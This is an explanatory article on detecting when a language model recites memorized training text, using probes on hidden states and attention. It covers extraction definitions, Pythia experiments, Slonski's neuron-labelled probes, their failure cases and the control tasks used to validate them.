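# Detecting recitation of memorized text from a language model's hidden states and attention

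## What is recitation of memorized text, and what can be measured inside a model during it?

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) until it predicts the next token well. Most of what the trained model writes matches no training document, but it sometimes reproduces a passage from its training text word for word, without a copy of that passage in the prompt. This is called recitation. Researchers are increasingly studying whether it produces signs inside the model that the output alone would not reveal.

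Programmers attach the MIT licence, a short legal notice, to free software. Given the prompt "Permission is hereby granted, free of charge, to any person obtaining a copy", a model that has memorized the notice would continue word for word, starting with "of this software and associated documentation files". *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) gives a real example with the Apache licence. The prompt ends with "required by applicable law or agreed", and a model with six billion weights continues exactly with "to in writing, software distributed under the License".

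Reciting a licence harms nobody, but models can also leak personal data and copyrighted work this way, according to *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Litigants now frequently cite research on the subject, as *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) notes. Recitation also distorts evaluations, because verbatim recall can inflate a model's scores without any real understanding (Slonski, 2024, *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*).

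### Four routes to the same confident word

After "free of", the model puts nearly all its probability on "charge". Researchers usually express this as the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A loss near zero means that the model was almost certain of the correct token. Earlier detection work treated near-zero loss as the sign of memorization, but Slonski objects that common phrases and other mechanisms lower the loss just as far.

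The model may be recalling the licence from its weights, which is recitation proper, or copying it from the prompt. Cooper and colleagues told a version of OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion weights, to repeat back 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 comparable passages from outside it. The model reproduced both sets at equal rates, so a perfect copy made this way is no evidence about what the weights hold.

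A list that runs 181, 182, 183 has one sensible continuation, so a model can supply it whether or not the list appeared in the training text. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, found such lists among the sequences that standard tests count as memorized, along with short phrases repeated over and over.

A fact such as "Harry Potter studies at Hogwarts" can be worded in many ways, whereas a passage has only one wording. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of the kinds of memorization, add that a correct answer does not show that the fact was in the training data. If the training text says that A is a student of B, and elsewhere that B is a professor at university X, a capable model can infer that A studies at X even if the text never states this directly.

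These routes are hard to separate within a single passage. "Free of charge" is an ordinary English phrase, and a model could finish it even if its weights held no trace of the licence. *Position*, a paper on the science of training (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), reports from earlier causal experiments that more than half of the interventions that produced memorized tokens used only the model's general language mechanisms. So there may be no pure "memory mode" for a detector to find that switches on at the first word of the licence and off at the last.

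### Extractable, memorized, member

Most studies use the same definition to label each passage as memorized or not. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) calls a string k-extractable if it exists in the training data and the model generates it from the k tokens before it. With the usual k of 32, the experimenter takes 64 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 32 (the prefix), lets it generate 32 more, and compares these with the true continuation (the suffix). The model uses greedy decoding, which outputs the most probable token at every step, so that a rerun gives the same result.

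The paper also grades near misses with a memorization score, the share of suffix positions where the two texts agree:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=33}^{64} [G_i = S_i]$$

Here $G_i$ is the generated token at position $i$, $S_i$ is the true token, and the bracket equals 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. A passage counts as extractable only if it scores 1. If the experimenter uses only this strict label, a passage with 31 of 32 tokens right, which scores 0.97, gets the same label as a passage with none right.

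The paper chose the number 32 only to limit computation, and for the same reason tested only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token training sequence. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) instead used 50 tokens each for the prompt and the continuation, and counted the correct continuation tokens before the first error. Of 13,450 paragraphs, the 442 with perfect continuations became the memorized group, and the 12,422 with at most ten correct tokens became the non-memorized group. Excluding the 586 paragraphs in between gives a clean contrast for studying mechanisms, but a detector tested only on the two extremes has an easier task than one in use.

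Greedy decoding also misses some memorized text. A model fails the test if its single best guess is wrong, even if it would produce the true suffix in one sample out of five. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore compares the greedy label with (n, p)-discoverable extraction, which counts a passage if it has at least probability p of appearing at least once in n sampled attempts. Requiring the full 32-token run also delays detection during training. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) tracked passages throughout training and found that a large fraction of their tokens became extractable well before the full run did.

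Extractability is the result of a test on a model. Membership is whether the text was in a data set. Memorization is a claim about what the weights hold, which we can't look up directly. People often infer one of these from another, but any such inference can be wrong.

A passage in a model's training data usually can't be extracted from the model. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages known to be in its training data. The model wrote the next 50 tokens exactly for 0.74% of the passages.

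The same paper also reports memorized text that is unlikely to be extracted. It counts a passage of *The Da Vinci Code* as memorized if Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gives it a higher probability than the model gives any passage of a later book by the same author, one too recent to be in the training data. By this test, the model has memorized 68.5% of the novel, but it would be likely to produce only 12.3% of it verbatim within 100,000 attempts.

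A match can also occur without memorization. When Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 for only ten tokens, it got them right for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of comparable Wikipedia passages written after the training data ended. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization therefore reflected how predictable the text was. At 50 tokens, the rate for the later text was 0.04%, which came from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data. The study did not test 32 tokens. The error in the standard label presumably falls between the two rates for later text, closer to the lower one for ordinary prose and higher for lists and boilerplate code.

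Membership inference, a separate line of work, tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Hartmann and colleagues explain that success shows the weights hold some information about the text, but not necessarily its wording. Biderman and colleagues report that membership inference barely beats guessing on the models that most recitation studies use. Detecting recitation is a narrower and probably easier task.

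### Why so many experiments use Pythia

Nobody can verify these labels without the training text, and most developers don't release theirs. *Pythia* (2023) introduced a family of models that share one architecture and were trained on the same data in the same order, so researchers can compare sizes without changing anything else. Their training text is the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of English text and code from 22 sources. There is also a public list of every 32-extractable sample that the test found for each model. Prashanth and colleagues, who sort these samples into their categories Recite, Reconstruct and Recollect, count about 411,000 for the model with 70 million weights and 1.87 million for the one with 12 billion.

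Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) say in *Guess or Recall?* that they chose Pythia because they needed the complete training data. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same reason for stopping at Pythia models of 2.8 billion weights, and describes repeating the work on OLMo as a future step.

The Pythia models are convenient to study, but they date from 2023, the largest is small by current standards, and none has had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A signal that is strong in Pythia may or may not be present in a large commercial system, and more experiments on Pythia can't show whether it is.

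### Following one token through the network

Pythia, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer, a stack of layers that share the same design. As an example, we can follow "of", the last token of the prompt "Permission is hereby granted, free of", through the layers.

The model first swaps the token for a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding. This vector then travels up through the layers, and each layer $l$ adds two contributions to it:

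$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

The vector $h_l$ is the hidden state after layer $l$, and the running sum is called the residual stream. The term $a_l$ comes from the layer's attention block, and $m_l$ from its feed-forward block, which many papers call the MLP.

Attention brings in information from other positions. The block has several heads. Each head computes a query vector $q_i$ for the current token and a key vector $k_j$ for every token up to and including it, and turns their match into shares:

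$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j' \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'}/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of these vectors. The shares $A_{ij}$ are the attention weights, and for each token they sum to one. The head uses them to average a further set of vectors, the values, and an output matrix writes the result into the residual stream. For "of", one head might draw mostly on "free" and another on "granted". Because tokens only look backwards, the weights for a 64-token passage fill the lower triangle of a 64 × 64 table, with one table for each head in each layer. GPT-Neo 125M, the small model that Stoehr and colleagues studied, has 12 layers of 12 heads and so 144 tables. Attention-based detectors take their reading here. Dentan and colleagues condense the tables of each layer and pass them to a classifier of the kind that recognises images.

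The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by an input matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. The intermediate values are the activations of individual neurons. Slonski uses both these activations and the layer outputs. Other activation-based detectors use the hidden state $h_l$ directly.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then rescales the scores into probabilities. "Charge" gets the highest probability. Output-probability baselines use only these probabilities. They compute the loss, the entropy (how widely the probability spreads over possible tokens), or Min-K% Prob, which averages the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens in a text. The logit lens applies the same final conversion to the hidden state of a middle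 layer, to check whether "charge" already has the highest score there.

We can also measure gradients, which show how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Stoehr and colleagues use them to look for the parts of GPT-Neo that matter most for memorized paragraphs. Computing gradients requires a finished continuation and a second, backward pass through the network, which is fine for research but awkward for a detector that has to run in real time.

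### Reading the signal and scoring the detector

A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations to predict whether the model is reciting memorized text. The simplest kind computes $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the hidden state (or some other set of activations) and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The experimenter fits $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples without changing the language model, then tests the probe on held-out examples. Some probes add a small hidden layer of their own.

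During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass, so all 32 prefix tokens have hidden states and attention weights before the model generates a new token. It then decodes one token per pass. A detector that needs only data from prefill could flag a recitation before it starts, while one that needs data from decoding can at best interrupt it. A detector like that of Dentan and colleagues, whose tables cover prefix and suffix together, can only classify a recitation after it has finished.

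Studies report detector performance with several metrics. Suppose a detector gives four recitations the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and gives five novel texts the scores 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. If it flags every text that scores above 0.5, it catches three of the four recitations, a recall of 75%, and wrongly flags one of the five novel texts, a false-positive rate of 20%. Three of the four flagged texts are recitations, a precision of 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is 0.75 here. AUC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a random recitation scores higher than a random novel text. The novel text scores higher in only one of the 20 possible pairs (0.6 against 0.4), so the AUC is 0.95.

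If novel text is a hundred times as common, with 500 pieces and the same spread of scores, the AUC is still 0.95 and the false-positive rate is still 20%. But the detector now raises 100 false alarms along with its three hits, so precision drops to about 3% and F1 to 0.06. Dentan and colleagues, like many others in this field, test on equal numbers from each class. That is a sensible way to test whether a signal exists, but the resulting F1 doesn't apply to text in which recitation is rare.

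## Can a classifier recognise memorized text from a model's activations?

A classifier can recognise memorized text from the activations of small open models. In December 2024, Slonski reported that probes on Pythia 1B, a model with one billion weights, sorted tokens into memorized and not memorized with 99.9% accuracy. That figure is easy to misread, because the labels used to train and score the probes came from a single neuron inside the same model. A smaller test in the same paper is better evidence.

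### Training a probe

The experimenter collects text that the model has memorized and text that it hasn't, and labels each token 1 or 0. The model then processes all of it, and the experimenter saves the activations at one layer for every token. For the linear probe $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, with the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimize the average of $-y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$, where $y$ is the label. If the entry of $w$ for some neuron ends up large and positive, high activity in that neuron pushes the score towards "memorized". A two-layer probe puts a set of intermediate units in between:

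$$p = \sigma\big(v \cdot \max(0,\, Uh + c) + b\big)$$

This lets it use combinations, such as a neuron that matters only when another one is quiet.

The last step is to score the probe on unseen text. The hidden state of Pythia 1B has 2,048 entries, so a linear probe has 2,049 adjustable numbers and can fit a small set of labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. The experimenter has to hold out whole texts, because splitting the tokens at random would put tokens from the same text in both the training and test sets. Rupa and Andy (2026) point out in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* that a probe trained on one memorized text and one control reaches 100% accuracy just by recognising the tokens.

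The labels also determine what the probe detects. *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection* (2024) uses the same kind of linear probe, following Alain and Bengio (2016), but labels each text by whether it was in the training data. Models can't recite most of their training data, so even a perfect version of that probe would be a poor detector of recitation.

### From 100 passages to one neuron

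Slonski started with texts that a model was likely to have memorized, including speeches, Bible passages, licences, nursery rhymes, song lyrics and pledges. The final set had 100 passages, all manually checked to confirm that Pythia 1B assigned very high probability to the correct next tokens. The first labels therefore depend on low loss, which Slonski objects to as a sign of memorization, and on a human judgement about which texts are famous. Slonski didn't look the passages up in the Pile or apply the 32-token extraction test.

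Each memorized passage had a counterpart of the same kind that the model had not memorized. For a famous speech, the counterpart was another speech of similar length and style. Slonski warns against using random text as the counterpart, because a probe could then learn to tell speeches and licences from ordinary web pages.

Slonski then labelled the tokens by hand, with three rules:

- If the model had memorized only part of a passage, only that part counted.
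- If the tokenizer had split a word, only its last token counted. After "gira" the model predicts "ffe" because it is finishing the word "giraffe", whatever the text.
- No passage could supply more than 100 tokens, so that a long document like the US Constitution would not dominate.

This gave 10,000 tokens, half of them memorized, or about 50 from each memorized passage.

The next step was to rank the model's neurons by how well each one separates the two groups. Slonski used Cohen's $d$, the difference between the group means in units of their pooled standard deviation. Because the two groups are the same size, this simplifies to

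$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{mem}} - \mu_{\text{non}}}{\sqrt{(s_{\text{mem}}^2 + s_{\text{non}}^2)/2}}$$

where $\mu$ is a group's mean activation and $s$ its standard deviation. Slonski treats a value of 1 as effective separation, which is generous. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the best possible cutoff at $d = 1$ classifies only 69% of tokens correctly. Reaching 99% takes a $d$ of about 4.7.

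Many neurons passed the threshold of 1, with the highest share among the intermediate neurons of the feed-forward blocks. The best of these in layer 10 separated the two groups with 99% accuracy by itself. Slonski illustrates the effect with neuron 6181 of that layer, whose value falls below −1.3 on memorized text. Its value is below this cutoff for the Gettysburg Address and above it for a less famous speech.

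The 99% is the best result among thousands of neurons, apparently measured on the same tokens that Slonski used to choose the neuron. Luck alone probably can't explain such a wide gap. But the search would pick up any consistent difference between the two groups, and famous speeches differ from obscure ones in ways besides fame.

### What the 99.9% measures

Slonski didn't want to use a single neuron as the final detector, because its value doesn't necessarily track how thoroughly the model has memorized a token and may also depend on other things. For example, one feed-forward neuron in layer 11 has a separate range of values when the token is "the", so a single cutoff would not suit every word. A probe can combine many neurons, but it needs far more than 10,000 labelled tokens.

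Slonski used neuron 1857 in layer 10 to produce the labels. It was the most reliable of several candidates in manual and automated tests. The tests included repeated text, recalled facts and simple patterns, all labelled as not memorized, to rule out neurons that respond to any confident prediction.

Slonski then used Pythia 1B to process 200,000 documents, about 400 million tokens, from SlimPajama, a public collection of cleaned text. Slonski labelled tokens as memorized wherever neuron 1857 stayed on the memorized side of its cutoff for at least ten tokens in a row. Runs on the other side became the non-memorized class. Slonski put flagged sequences with an average loss above 2 in a separate file. This produced one million tokens of each class, and probes trained on them matched the labels on 99.9% of the tokens in a validation set from the same source.

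So the figure measures how well the probes predict the state of neuron 1857. A probe with access to the layer-10 feed-forward activations could get a perfect score by finding that neuron among its inputs. If the neuron wrongly flags a disclaimer as memorized, a probe that does the same is counted as correct. The ten-token rule also removes stretches where the neuron's state fluctuates, which are the hard cases. Slonski did not check the labels against the training data. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which may not contain a given passage from SlimPajama.

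Accuracy was already very high at layer 3, seven layers before neuron 1857 computes its value. A probe there can't read the neuron's value, so it must be using information that predicts what the neuron will do. That information could partly be genre. Slonski acknowledges that the memorized class came mostly from particular kinds of text, such as books, speeches and licences, while the other class could be anything, and that a probe might use this difference.

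Slonski therefore ran a separate test on a curated set in which both classes come from the same distribution, for example memorized speeches and other speeches. The two-layer probe stayed near 100%. This is the strongest detection result in the paper, because a probe that had only learned to recognise legal language or oratory would fail the test.

This result leaves some doubt because Slonski gives no size for the curated set and doesn't state whether its texts differ from the 100 pairs used to find the neuron. Slonski also makes no comparison with a classifier that sees only the words. *From Representation to Readout* (2026), which studies probes for membership, counts a probe as informative only if it beats such a classifier and drops to chance when the labels are shuffled.

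### Disclaimers, templates and near misses

The flagged sequences with an average loss above 2 are an obvious place to look for mistakes. A loss of 2 means that the model gave the correct tokens a probability of about 14% on average (strictly, the geometric mean), which is far too low for recitation. Slonski read 1,000 of them:

| Type of sequence | Share |
|---|---|
| Memorized text with a few badly predicted tokens | 79.2% |
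| Calls to action ("Click here to...") | 10.6% |
| Disclaimers ("By clicking next, you agree that we...") | 7.4% |
| Other | 2.8% |

The first row is mostly templates. Many websites use the same paragraph and change only a name or a specification, so the model can predict the shared wording but not the details that vary. Slonski counts these as correct detections. Whether they should count depends on the classifier's purpose, since any template with an unpredictable name in the suffix would fail a 32-token extraction test.

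The calls to action and disclaimers, about 18% of the sample, are real errors. Slonski suggests that the model processes them like memorized text because they resemble one another so closely. Neuron 1857 had also flagged them, so Slonski concludes that the probes aren't at fault. That seems right, but it also means that the probes reproduced the labeller's mistakes.

This sample can't reveal false alarms on text that the model predicts well. If the probe wrongly flags "free of charge" in an ordinary sentence, the sequence is left out because its loss is low. Slonski did check for missed memorization by examining all sequences with an average loss below 1 that neither the memorization probe nor a second probe for repetition had flagged, and found another known explanation for each. Common phrases are the standard objection to loss-based detection, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate for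 them.

Slonski's remedy for the high-loss errors was to train new probes on a graded label. Non-memorized tokens kept the label 0, and memorized tokens got

$$\text{label} = \left(1 - \frac{\min(\text{loss}, 2)}{2}\right)^2$$

A token the model predicts with near certainty gets a label close to 1. If the model gives "provide" a probability of 80% and splits the rest between "supply" and similar words, the loss is 0.22 and the label is 0.79. At a probability of 50% the label is 0.43, and at a loss of 2 or more it is 0.

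With the new labels, the average score of the misclassified tokens fell from 0.91 to 0.27, while the average for correctly flagged tokens fell only from 0.94 to 0.82. This makes the probe more useful for detecting verbatim output. However, the probe now partly predicts the model's own loss on the next token, so it is harder to tell how much information it provides beyond the output probabilities.

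### Recall, repetition and plain certainty

A model is about as confident when it copies a sentence from earlier in the prompt as when it recalls one from its weights. To distinguish copying from recall, Slonski used the same procedure to train a second probe on repeated and non-repeated text, and it also reached nearly 100%. The probe even detected inexact copies, such as a blog post's title repeated in its web address in lower case with hyphens.

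Slonski then applied both probes to memorized speeches, with and without other versions of the speech earlier in the prompt. Scores run from 0 to 100:

| Text placed before the speech | Memorization, layer 9 | Memorization, layer 15 | Repetition, layer 9 | Repetition, layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.8 | 98.6 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Five versions rewritten with synonyms | 50.4 | 47.2 | 51.6 | 44.6 |
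| Five exact copies | 37.6 | 40.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Slonski describes this as a tug-of-war between repetition and memory, in which repetition is stronger. Consistent with this, the model's loss on the memorized text rises from 0.15 to 0.92 when the five rewritten versions come first.

Part of the opposition may come from the method, though. Slonski chose the labelling neuron partly because it stays on the non-memorized side for repeated text, and the memorization probe learned from that neuron's labels. Such a probe should score lower on copied text even if the two processes don't compete inside the model. The score of about 41 with exact copies is also hard for a detector to use, because it averages over speeches that behave differently and Slonski can't tell whether the model is still drawing on its weights in those cases.

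Entry 1668 of the residual stream was consistently at the top of the Cohen's $d$ ranking across the layers, but it tracks the model's certainty about the next token rather than memorization specifically. From layer 4 onward, its value is low whenever the model gives its top prediction a high probability, whether it is reciting, repeating, finishing a word or retrieving a fact. At layer 13, its correlation with that probability is about −0.7, so it accounts for roughly half of the probability's variation.

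A detector built on the top-ranked neuron would have measured the model's confidence rather than memorization. Pairing each famous speech with another speech doesn't prevent this, because the model is more confident on the famous one. Preventing it requires examples of text that the model predicts confidently but hasn't memorized, like those Slonski added when choosing the labelling neuron.

### Can a prompt fool the probe?

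Slonski also tried to mislead the probe by changing the text before a speech, and averaged the probe's score over the first 20 usable tokens. For speeches the model had not memorized, the score normally starts near 54 at layer 0, close to a coin toss, and falls to 0.2 by layer 9 and 0 by layer 15. Adding a sentence that attributes the text to the Bible raised the score at layer 0 to 86, but it still fell to 9 by layer 9 and 2 by layer 15. Scores from the first few layers therefore depend heavily on whether the prompt mentions a source that models often memorize.

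The effect was stronger when five memorized speeches preceded the new one. The score rose to 52 at layer 9 and was still 25 at layer 15, while five unmemorized speeches left it near zero. The model's predictions hardly changed, so the probe was detecting recitation where there was none. The effect typically disappeared after the first 20 tokens, but a detector running on a long document full of famous quotations would presumably raise some false alarms each time the text moved on to something new.

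A speech that the model did know was harder to hide. Attributing it to the wrong source left the layer-15 score at 99, and putting it in the middle of an unrelated book lowered the score only to 90. The only prompt change that worked was the set of five synonym versions, which lowered the score to 47. When Slonski also rewrote the target speech with synonyms, the score fell to 4. The model still predicted the rewritten speech better than unfamiliar speeches given the same treatment, with a loss of 1.26 against 1.7, so some trace of the original remained that the probe didn't detect. Slonski did not test a rewritten speech on its own, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the new wording and how much from the repetition.

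A last test put a full stop between every pair of words ("I . have . the . best . mom"). The model became much worse at predicting the next word, yet the probe still largely recognised the memorized text. With a full stop only after every tenth word, the model's predictions worsened only for the word right after each stop. In "tears and blood", a full stop before the last word changed the prediction from a certain "blood" to an even split between "blood" and "sweat". So the probe can detect memorized text even when the model can't continue it. A high score therefore means that recitation is possible, but the output may still differ from the memorized text.

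Slonski expects the approach to work on other models, but each probe works only on the model it was trained on. The paper also reports that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations makes the model lose memorized passages, which suggests that the signal helps produce the recitation.

### Idioms and the limits of averages

In an earlier study, *ROME* (March 2024), Li, Zhao and Wen examined hidden states without training a probe. They tested Meta's Llama 2 with seven billion weights on 850 English idioms. They gave the model everything but the last word ("No pain, no") and counted the idiom as memorized if the model's next word was right. They then compared the memorized idioms with the rest by text, output probabilities and last-layer hidden states.

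The model gave its answers an average probability of 0.40 when they were right and 0.27 when they were wrong. The hidden states of memorized idioms had a slightly lower mean (−0.0021 against 0.0048) and a lower variance (1.60 against 1.75). The difference in means is about 0.005 as a Cohen's $d$, the measure Slonski uses, which is too small to be useful for detection.

The hidden states may still contain the information despite the small number. An average gives every entry of the vector the same weight, so a neuron that rises for memorized text and another that falls cancel out. A probe does better because it gives each entry its own weight.

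The model completed every idiom longer than nine words and did worse on idioms with a long final word, so the gap in variance between the groups could reflect length. Li and colleagues found a larger gap with questions about celebrities' parents, where the variance was 0.47 for right answers and 0.80 for wrong ones. But they averaged the hidden states over the whole name for right answers and over the first four tokens for wrong ones, and averaging over different numbers of tokens can change the variance by itself. These questions also test facts, which a model can know without reciting anything. Li and colleagues warn that their findings are hard to explain and may not apply beyond their setup.

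### Probes with other labels

Later studies have mostly looked for labels that don't come from a neuron. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, got theirs by training a model to memorize. They trained GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, to add four numbers, but when the last two numbers were one of ten special pairs, such as 91+497, the answer was an arbitrary code. On new problems with these pairs, the model sometimes produced the code and sometimes the correct total, and swapping the first two numbers could change which one it produced.

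Each flip gives two almost identical prompts, one for each class, so the classifier can't succeed by recognising a genre. Huang and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the hidden states of each layer, and accuracy improved substantially in the deeper layers. They saw the same pattern in a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with three billion weights. This is cleaner evidence than Slonski's that hidden states reflect how the model will answer, and not only what it has read. But the memorized text was a short code that the researchers planted, which is very different from a page of a novel.

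Other detectors use only the prompt. *ISACL* (2025) does this to estimate the risk that a model will leak copyrighted text. *CopyShield* (2026) trains a logistic regression on the hidden state of the last prompt token, using 400 inputs that involve copyrighted text and 400 neutral passages and questions. The best of six layers, layer 20, reached an AUC of 0.936. At the standard cutoff of 0.5, the classifier caught 87% of the copyright cases, with a false-positive rate of 11.3%. That is well short of 99.9%, although the two numbers aren't directly comparable. This detector makes its prediction before the model writes anything, and its labels come from the inputs rather than the model's own activity.

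Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, returned to single tokens, this time with a second model as the yardstick. They take a reference model that knows the same kind of text but has had less exposure to the passages in question, and compute for each token

$$\omega_t = \log p_{\text{target}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Both models would give "charge" a high probability after "free of", so $\omega_t$ is near zero there. If the target gives a digit of somebody's phone number a probability of 0.9 and the reference gives it 0.1, $\omega_t$ is 2.2. The measure directly addresses the common phrases that Slonski's error analysis could not examine.

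Zhang and colleagues tested $\omega_t$ by comparing models that had trained on certain sequences with models that hadn't. Values of $\omega_t$ from 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models identified the tokens that benefited most from such training in a 6.9-billion-parameter model, with an AUC of 0.95. The larger model's confidence alone had an AUC of 0.48, no better than guessing. In ordinary text from the Pile, tokens with a positive $\omega_t$ were 7.7 times as likely as the rest to be part of a 20-token verbatim reproduction.

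These results validate only the label, not the probe. A running system can't use the reference model, so Zhang and colleagues derive a direction $u$ in the hidden state at one layer and flag a token if the response $u \cdot h_t$ exceeds a cutoff. They choose $u$ so that the response is large where a change in the hidden state would most reduce the probability of high-$\omega_t$ tokens. In several experiments, they set the cutoff to flag about one in ten calibration tokens. They caution that a flagged token is only a candidate for memorized text, since a high value can also come from ordinary learning.

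Their measurements also cast doubt on the assumption behind Slonski's ten-token runs. In a version of Qwen3 they had fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, runs of tokens with a positive $\omega_t$ lasted 1.64 tokens on average, and 61% were a single token long. A model can reproduce a passage word for word even when only some of the tokens depend on its having seen the passage before. Slonski's labels treat every token in such a passage alike, apart from the split words, whereas $\omega_t$ identifies the few that the model could not have predicted otherwise.

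## Does such a classifier read memorization or the wording of the text?

Such a classifier detects both memorization and wording. In Pythia 70M, the smallest model in the family, more than half of the average memorization signal also appears when the network has random weights and so can't have memorized anything. The rest is concentrated in the deeper layers, and the evidence for it comes from a handful of passages.

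A probe trained on one memorized text and one control can tell them apart just by recognising their tokens. Putting different sentences in front of each text gives more examples, but every example of a given text still contains the same words. Rupa and Andy tried such a probe on a toy model that had memorized an invented launch code, and the probe's accuracy stayed at 1.000 even after they trained the model to stop producing the code.

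### Four other things a probe could detect

| What the probe may be detecting | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The particular string | The words of the MIT licence | Test on a passage absent from the probe's training set |
| Genre | Legal language in general | Legal text that the model has not memorized |
| Vocabulary | Words that happen to be commoner in the memorized set | A classifier that sees only the words, or a network with random weights |
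| General predictability | The model's confidence in a list of consecutive numbers | Predictable text that the model has not memorized |

None of these controls replaces the others. For example, if a probe trained on the Apache licence also flags the MIT licence, it can't be relying on one string, but it may well have learned to detect legal English.

The probe itself may also be too flexible. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on, using the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model. For comparison they built a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. "Dog" might always be label 12. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can succeed only by learning each word's label separately. The difference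 between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Two-layer, 1,000 intermediate units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two-layer, 10 intermediate units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large two-layer probe gained a tenth of a percentage point on the real task, and was almost as good at learning random labels. Slonski's near-perfect two-layer probe therefore calls for caution, since such a probe can learn a lot about individual words from a million labelled tokens per class. The best layer can also depend on whether layers are ranked by accuracy or selectivity. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

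But accuracy on a control task depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, so it doesn't measure the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random weights.

Assigning random labels to individual words also fails to detect higher-level shortcuts, such as genre. A better control targets the shortcut that a probe is most likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control in a different setting, where probes predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Early positions succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting the position. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which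 preserves only each position's success rate. The real probes had a higher AUC than these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. The equivalent for memorization would be to shuffle labels within each genre, such as among licences or among speeches.

### Leaving one passage out

Rupa and Andy use a protocol designed to rule out string identity. It has four steps.

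1. Collect passages to which the model assigns a high probability. This is the memorized pool. On Pythia 70M, seven of nine candidates qualified: the MIT, Apache, GPL and BSD software licences, a Creative Commons notice, a standard piece of Python code, and the pseudo-Latin filler text "lorem ipsum".
2. Write a control for each passage. In the current version of the paper this is a paraphrase in the same register, so that a licence is compared with other legal language.
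3. Put each of 24 short neutral prefixes, such as "Here is a passage:", before every text, and save the hidden state of the last token at every layer.
4. At each layer, train a linear probe on all the passages but one, together with their controls, and test it on the passage left out. Repeat until every passage has been left out once, then average the accuracies.

To score well, the probe has to use a feature that is common to the model's processing of the original Apache, GPL and BSD licences and also appears with the MIT licence. It can't rely on the exact wording of the MIT licence, because the probe wasn't trained on that licence.

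The average can still be high for reasons unrelated to memorization. The paraphrases might all be slightly wordier than the originals, for example. Rupa and Andy therefore run the whole procedure again without memorized text. In the current version, second paraphrases take the place of the originals, and the probe has to tell them from the first paraphrases. The accuracy on this null comparison shows how much a probe can achieve from differences in wording. For each layer $d$, they define the memorization-specific gap as

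$$\Delta_{\text{mem}}(d) = \text{accuracy}_{\text{memorized}}(d) - \text{accuracy}_{\text{null}}(d)$$

For example, at layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium (345 million weights), the probe was right on 16 of the 24 tests for the MIT licence (0.667) and on every test for the other six passages. The average is (0.667 + 6)/7 = 0.952. The null at this layer was 0.503, so the gap is +0.449, the largest in that model. At layer 12, the probe scored exactly 0.50 on both the Python code and the pseudo-Latin. The average there was 0.845 and the null was 0.524, so the gap is +0.321.

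A version of the paper dated May 2026 describes the controls differently. There, each control has the same opening as the memorized passage, followed by a random completion of the same length, and the null uses passages that the model has not memorized. Random completions would be a much weaker control than paraphrases, because the probe could simply learn to recognise broken text. The results of the two versions are nevertheless close:

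| Model | Memorized passages | Accuracy, May version | Null, May version | Gap, May version | Gap, current version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 7 | 0.772 | 0.449 | +0.323 | +0.347 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 7 | 0.749 | 0.558 | +0.191 | +0.191 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 0.907 | 0.608 | +0.299 | +0.297 |

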